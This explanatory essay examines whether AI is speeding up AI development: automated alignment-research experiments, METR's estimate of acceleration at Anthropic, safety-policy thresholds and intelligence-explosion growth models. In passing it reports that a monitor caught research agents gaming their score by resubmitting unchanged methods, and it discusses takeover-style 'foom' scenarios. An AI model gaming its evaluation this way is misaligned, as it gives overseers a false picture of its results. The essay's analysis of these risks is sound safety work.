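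In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to reduce in a small model, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it without clearly damaging the model's general abilities. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

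Several benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. With three benchmarks, the score is

(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

where each c is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. A method that achieves 40%, 40% and 10% scores about 25%. One that achieves 80%, 80% and nothing scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by fixing only the easy part of a problem.

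For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, and 74% of the methods used the small model's own outputs instead. In these cases, one AI system designed the self-training procedure that improved another.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people never saw their ideas tested and could not revise them, while the agents learned from one attempt to the next. The agents also produced roughly 150 scored methods per fault, compared with about four human ideas. If the agents' methods and the human ideas had come from the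 same distribution of quality, the best one would still have been an agent's about 97% of the time (150 out of 154).

Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, but think it supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results. This is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150.

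Starting an agent from a human idea made no clear difference to its final score. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no clear difference either, although different directions had helped in the earlier Anthropic study. The later agents may have needed less help finding different approaches because they ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of the research literature, although people had produced most of that literature.

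A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even without cheating, automated research on questions that lack clear tests could produce convincing work with serious errors that both people and agents miss. The ten faults, by contrast, were suitable for agents because good benchmarks for them already existed.

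### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the kind of questions researchers face when no benchmark exists. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works with tables has changed in character. The answers were not online, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same problems, graded what the agents wrote.

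Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and full internet access. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, and thought a few minor findings were interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

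The agents abandoned their best ideas too easily after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. The author who graded its paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

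The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways but used up its budget in just over two days.

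Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. People helped the agents by fixing a software fault, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite. The graders' bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, but the scores apply only to the models tested. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

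### Staying with the first plan

A larger study found the same reluctance to change course in work that does have a score. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench. They distinguished an agent's strategy, meaning its training algorithm, source of data and sequence of training stages, from the execution of that strategy, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings. The gap between the best possible score and the agent's score then has two parts:

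V* − V = (V* − V*(s)) + (V*(s) − V)

V* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s) is the best that the agent's strategy s could reach, and V is the agent's actual score. If these are 80, 65 and 60, better execution can add at most 5 points, and the other 15 require a different strategy. Nobody knows the two maximum values in practice, but the equation explains why an agent can work hard and still make little progress.

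Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small part.

Lim and colleagues then gave a Claude Opus 4.6 agent a research journal, a library of techniques and a second agent to evaluate its work. With this help, the first agent closed 75% of the gap between the starting model and the official assistant, up from 49%. It adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. When a person persuaded it to start with a different strategy, it stuck to that one.

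Telling the agent to switch strategies partway through was more effective. On all three benchmarks tested, switching produced better results than carrying on, by as much as 17.4 points. When told only to reconsider, without a named alternative, the agent kept its existing strategy every time.

The agents may have had good reason to switch strategies rarely, since they averaged fewer than four training runs per attempt and their first strategy may sometimes have been the best. The mid-run switches show that a better strategy was available in those cases. They are better evidence than the low switching rate, but there was only one per benchmark, and the researchers chose when to switch and which strategy to switch to.

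A simple rule about when to change approach may help. The controlling agent in A-Evolve-Training had standing instructions to switch to other kinds of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. Lim and colleagues similarly recommend requiring a decision after each evaluation about whether to continue or switch. Such a rule is harder to apply to the questions Kirgis and colleagues used, because no score shows when progress has stalled.

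### Who chooses what to study?

A still larger experiment gave agents more control over the research questions. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 936 agents each produced a study during 12 weeks of research. People chose broad themes, including post-training, and the agents chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Language models produced at least some of the ratings, so the exact figures are less certain. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

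OpenAI's agents still struggle with some engineering work, as well as with research judgment and planning experiments. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeed at different technical tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks that involved the software that runs finished models. Repairing a rented machine for one experiment is evidently easier than writing code that a whole company will depend on.

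In all six of the projects below, agents designed and ran most of the experiments. The differences are in the other steps:

| Project | Choosing the question | Judging results | Deciding what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | A person | A fixed score | The agent |
| A-Evolve-Training | The competition's organisers | The leaderboard, with analysis by agents | A controlling agent, under rules that people wrote |
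| Weak-to-strong supervision | People, who also assigned broad directions | A fixed score | The agents |
| Ten alignment failures | People | Benchmarks that people chose | The agents |
| Questions from unpublished papers | The papers' authors | AI reviewers during the work, the authors at the end | The agents |
| 936 AI scientists | People chose themes, agents chose hypotheses | Agents, then a comparison with human papers | The agents |

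### Why improving another model does not close the loop

Later rounds of A-Evolve-Training benefited from a better plan, but the agents were no better at research afterwards, and the Nemotron model they trained did not run a fifth round. *Athanor* (2026) has the same one-way structure. It uses four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to post-train a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, without research advice from people. However well the training goes, so small a model is unlikely to replace Opus 5.5 as the researcher.

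An AI system's work on a different model can still contribute to a self-improvement loop if the results are used to build the next AI researcher. Chen, Wang and Qu say that the gains from automated AI research compound across systems rather than within one. The first step would be to train a later Claude with a method that Claude discovered on a small model, but the attempt with Sonnet 4 failed.

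In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on automated audits of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had used the same audits to guide its work, so they were not an independent test. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment.

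To close this loop, Opus 4.8, the model that Sonnet 5 trained, would have to become the researcher and beat Sonnet 5 in an improver comparison. Opus 4.8 was already the more capable model, so it would also have to beat a copy of itself without Sonnet 5's training. There is little reason to expect that it would, because the training was meant to improve its behaviour, not its research.

A more direct route is to train models to do research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) supplies a large set of post-training tasks for agents to attempt. Training on records of these attempts can then build the skill into the model's weights, so that it doesn't depend on the scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues expect returns to shift from diminishing to accelerating only if the agents that a loop discovers are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them.

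*RSI-Env* (2026) reports a small example in which the improved system took over the research. An agent that answered 82% of a set of factual questions correctly edited its own scaffold and reached 85%. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train its model, which raised the score to 88%. The second gain was no larger than the first, and both gains were in factual accuracy rather than research skill. The experiment also didn't test the original agent at writing the training examples, so it might have achieved the same three-point gain.

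## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI development

Agents can run hundreds of experiments without speeding up a company's progress much if experiments aren't the bottleneck. Measuring whether AI speeds up AI development therefore requires measuring the whole process. The commonly quoted figures measure four different things: the share of code AI writes, the share of research it leads, the productivity staff report, and the pace at which new models improve. Figures for all four exist for Anthropic, and they differ widely.

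| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% of merged code | Whether the code speeds up research |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% in August 2026 | How important the work is, and how long it would have taken without AI |
| Self-reported productivity | About 12 times, in October 2026 | Time that projects spend waiting for experiments, chips or decisions |
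| Pace of capability gains | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | What caused the change |

### Code, tasks and self-reports

A high share of AI-written code among the code a company merges, or accepts into its software, is a poor guide to speed. Agents can add code that engineers would never have bothered to write, and the share cannot exceed 100% however fast research becomes. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day as of the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

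In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" still meant working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Figures like this one, or OpenAI's success rates for its agents on different technical tasks, describe what agents can do but don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

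The largest estimates come from staff reporting on their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Much of this data came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator, considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

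Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the development cycle s times faster, while the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast (f = 0.55, s = 12), the whole cycle is about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the cycle would be only 2.2 times as fast.

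It is also unclear what people mean when they say AI makes them several times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI tools if all its technical employees worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood calls this fourfold serial labour acceleration and thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing it.

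Experiments could in principle replace self-reports, but they have become harder to run. In a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, 57 software developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR found that wider use of AI made its effect on individual tasks harder to measure. For example, if developers avoid submitting tasks they would hate to do without AI, the results leave out the tasks where AI helps most. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and how they were framed, and earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects.

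### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best public evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

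Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in algorithms, internal surveys, headcounts, and figures for spending on AI agents and the computing power used in training. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff. This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

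Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What 1.9 times means

METR's main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, created the original index to put models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Its method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses the values that best fit

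expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If α is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is ten points more capable scores 73%. The same ten-point difference changes the score much less near the top, from 95% for a model 30 points above the difficulty to 98% for one 40 points above it. An index made from nearly saturated benchmarks is therefore less precise about the newest models. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

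METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the scores would rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because of data from the newer models. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this with only the public models.

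The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR also reports disagreement within its team.

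This ratio depends as much on the baseline as on recent progress. If the index is rising by 19 points a year, a baseline of 10 points a year gives an acceleration of 1.9. If that early growth was unusually slow, a fairer baseline of 13 would reduce the acceleration to about 1.5. METR lists a slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

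### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but that alone would not make its line on the graph steeper. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, a company that triples its compute every year would see a straight line. For compute alone to make the line 1.9 times as steep, the company would have to start multiplying its compute by about eight every year (3^1.9). METR, which had Anthropic's training compute figures, says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

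Other explanations are harder to exclude. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a major research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they cannot account for how long it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

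That does not mean that AI was doing 80% of the research, or that AI alone had doubled the pace. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the acceleration is the extra 0.9. Other causes would contribute a fifth of this, so without AI the rate would be 1.18. The AI research acceleration, or the factor by which AI raises the pace over what it would otherwise have been, is then

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

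The same calculation gives 1.2 if the true overall rate is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 if it is three times. All three results depend on the 80% figure being right, which METR considers very uncertain.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote in a statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

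### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Under their agreement, METR could not prevent this, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

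Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other companies develop AI faster. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. Both concerns are plausible, but the redactions leave the public unable to verify the 80% attribution, which is the conclusion that any claim about recursion most depends on.

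Thezvi reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR describes it more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The redactions are therefore a reason to treat the estimate as uncertain, but they don't justify raising it.

### Spending on AI's own labour

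Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, objects that training compute is only one kind of compute. AI agents that write code, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results need inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model. Every leading company has enormously expanded its inference compute since METR's baseline period. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of the acceleration probably reflects faster growth in inputs such as spending, but do not settle how large AI's own contribution was.

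Inference spending pays for the AI's work, so a speedup from more spending still comes from AI. But it doesn't show that the AI has become a better researcher. If Anthropic ran ten times as many copies of the same model, research might speed up even though no model had improved. An improver comparison would give the old and the new model the same budget. METR's comparison of two periods does not hold the budget constant, so it cannot separate the effect of better AI researchers from the effect of more of them.

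### Other companies' models

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the wider comparison understates its real progress.

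Ramez Naam, a technology writer, adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading models. Following others is probably easier than finding new methods, so a company can speed up for a while without help from AI. This explanation fits less well once Anthropic is in the lead, which may be why METR gives causes other than AI more weight in late 2025 than in October 2026.

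### Well-specified tasks and better self-training

METR's finding concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, working towards goals that managers have set. If so, a doubling on these tasks is weak evidence about whether AI can choose research directions, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did poorly.

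There is a further difficulty. The tasks in the index are the kind on which self-training works best, because a program can score the attempts. An improvement in self-training could therefore steepen the line even if AI systems had done nothing to improve how Anthropic builds models. Three imaginary cases would look alike on the graph:

- Anthropic's engineers write a larger and more varied set of practice problems. The same training procedure now produces a better model, and people deserve the credit.
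- A fixed procedure has each model generate practice data for the next. A stronger model makes better data, much as a stronger AlphaGo Zero produced better games, but nothing changes in the procedure.
- Claude designs new practice problems, or a more accurate program for scoring them. An AI system has now changed the improvement procedure, and if the resulting model designs still better problems, the loop is recursive.

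METR's exclusion of training compute does not show which of these happened, because all three could occur without compute growing any faster. METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but Bot Mutiny notes that the public version does not break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by training stage. Some of the measured gain could easily be ordinary self-training that people have made more effective, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

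### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam's own criticism, from November 2026, concerns the gap between benchmarks and the work that researchers do. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of four hours at 80% success in early 2026. Forecasters often extend such figures with the capabilities index, on the rule of thumb that five index points double the horizon:

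h₂ = h₁ × 2^(Δ/5)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two models' horizons and Δ is the difference in their scores. By this rule, a model 25 points ahead can handle tasks 32 times as long.

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that people inside the companies gave their agents. Naam estimates that the agents' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on these internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

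Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, whereas an expert who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be large, at about three and four times. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

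His trend has a weakness too, because researchers tend to give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve. This could hold down the measured success rate even if the agents were getting better quickly. A benchmark avoids the problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but it leaves out much of what makes real work difficult.

An agent with a short time horizon can still produce a large speedup. Thirty 16-minute tasks add up to eight hours of work, so an agent that does most of them well can save a researcher a lot of time if the results are quick to check. Naam's data are strong evidence that current agents can't reliably take over long projects, but much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and attributes most of the gain to assistance.

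### Assistance, with some recursion

METR's evidence is strongest on assistance. Claude does a lot of useful work in AI development under human direction. Because this work produces a better Claude, it is also weak recursion in Ball's sense, and he calls METR's study "undeniably good evidence" of it. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its successor autonomously. METR's finding on autonomous contributions is consistent with this, and Amodei has written that today's AI cannot yet build its successor without people.

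It is less certain whether each Claude model is better than the last at improving Claude. Self-reported productivity has risen from one model to the next, which suggests that each is, but self-reports are weak evidence. A direct test would be to give Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model the same training code, budget and human help, then compare the savings they find. Anthropic could run this test more easily than anyone outside the company.

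### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
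2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The doubling applies to the overall pace, and AI does not have to cause all of it, so a company could meet the threshold even if AI research acceleration were only 1.6. Because the first condition depends on what Anthropic "expects", Anthropic can meet it before any existing model has produced the doubling. According to Rodriguez, by the time it meets that condition, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

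Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

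In November, Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which relies on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

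A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the card covers one model and the prospectus the direction of the company's research. McCandlish had also promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

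On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Anthropic waits two weeks before using new models to help with research on their successors, but exempts safety work from this wait.

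The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher bar for speed. A model reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, measured against how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, which a model could reach either by being a superhuman research scientist or by enabling a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

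A fivefold speedup is well above even the threefold rate that METR considers possible at Anthropic. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's speed test on the same evidence. The policies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Someone has to identify that rate from a period when coding assistants were already spreading.

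## What each kind of loop implies for forecasts

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on a forecast of AI progress, and such a forecast should consider which loop is producing the gains. AlphaGo Zero's success in 2017 started a debate about what rapid gains from self-play imply.

### The 2017 argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario called "foom". Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood it, Hanson expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero was a simple program that used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without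 it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to being far better than any human.

Yudkowsky credited AlphaGo Zero's progress to improvements in the architecture and did not call the system recursive. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

Hanson did not call it recursive either. He saw the program as one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. Computer science has many such tools, each superhuman at certain tasks, but most real problems require complicated combinations of them. Hanson was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across nearly all the tasks in an economy, and he considered one more tool weak evidence about that.

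Yudkowsky's argument combines two different speeds. The three days of training show how fast self-play worked once DeepMind had a good procedure, while the two years show how fast people found better procedures. Neither shows how fast an AI system could find them, since no AI system designed AlphaGo Zero.

Yudkowsky's narrower point that progress can be very fast without recursion still holds, so ruling out recursion does not rule out sudden gains. Hanson's point about breadth also holds, because Go has exact rules and an automatic way to check results, and most work in an economy has neither.

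### A curve that flattens

Suppose a system scores 40 points on an open-ended scale, and its self-training procedure can raise that score to 80 at most. If each month of training closes half the remaining gap, the score rises to 60, then 70, then 75. Someone who extrapolated from the first month's gain would predict 100 by the third month. Self-training often levels off in roughly this way.

A better procedure can restart progress. If researchers replace the old procedure with one that can reach 120, the next month adds 22.5 points, slightly more than the first month did. Over a long period, a series of such replacements looks like steady progress. A forecast of progress beyond the current plateau therefore depends on how often better procedures will arrive and who or what will find them.

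### When better software finds better software

Economists usually model this search with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how researchers have adapted it to AI. In its simplest form, software improves at the rate

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of software, meaning how much AI developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power.
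- R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ is the return to effort. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for example because they duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

If the number of human researchers stays fixed, R is constant and growth slows whenever β is above zero. If AI does the research instead, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

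The table shows what this means if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. All the values are illustrative.

| Who does the research | β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| AI | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| AI | 0.5 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 10.4 months |

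In the middle row, AI does all the research and each improvement supplies more researchers, but progress still slows down. The feedback shortens the second doubling, which would take about 21 months with fixed human effort and the same β, but it doesn't fully offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Full automation of AI research therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

Steady past progress doesn't show that ideas have stayed equally easy to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a company could keep doubling its software every 12 months without help from AI by raising research effort about 78% each time. A forecaster has to ask whether the company can keep funding those increases.

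Small differences in the parameters change the forecast a lot. In the last row, software improves a thousandfold in about seven and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.3, the same improvement would take just over three years.

If the doublings in the last row kept getting shorter in the same proportion, infinitely many of them would fit into 15 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He also argues that models like this one make such acceleration look too easy, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next.

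Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose it stays at six months, and successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4 and 16. Software is then 128 times better after 18 months. This growth is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, so a minimum training time rules it out but still allows very fast progress.

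### Is the feedback strong enough?

Whether the feedback can sustain an acceleration by itself is the main question in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

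return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The first is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1. For the third, they estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, or about 15% per point.

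The second quantity is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from coding assistants. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Taken at face value, this means productivity doubles every eight points, or rises about 9% per point, well below the required 15%.

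The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstates the gain, and research as a whole speeds up less than the engineers do. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which supports a smaller but still substantial gain. Exactly doubling productivity over the same 16 points would be a gain of about 4% per point.

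The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only triple, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The fourfold survey figure would then exceed the threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the return to research may be lower than 1.

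The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the effect of the next few points. Anthropic's staff later reported that their productivity had doubled again between Claude Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. If those two models were less than 4.5 points apart, that doubling would meet the condition, though this evidence is also weak because it is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not strong enough yet but seems to be strengthening. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

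### Spurts that run out

An acceleration can fade if AI speeds up only part of the process, because the remaining parts soon take up most of the time. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

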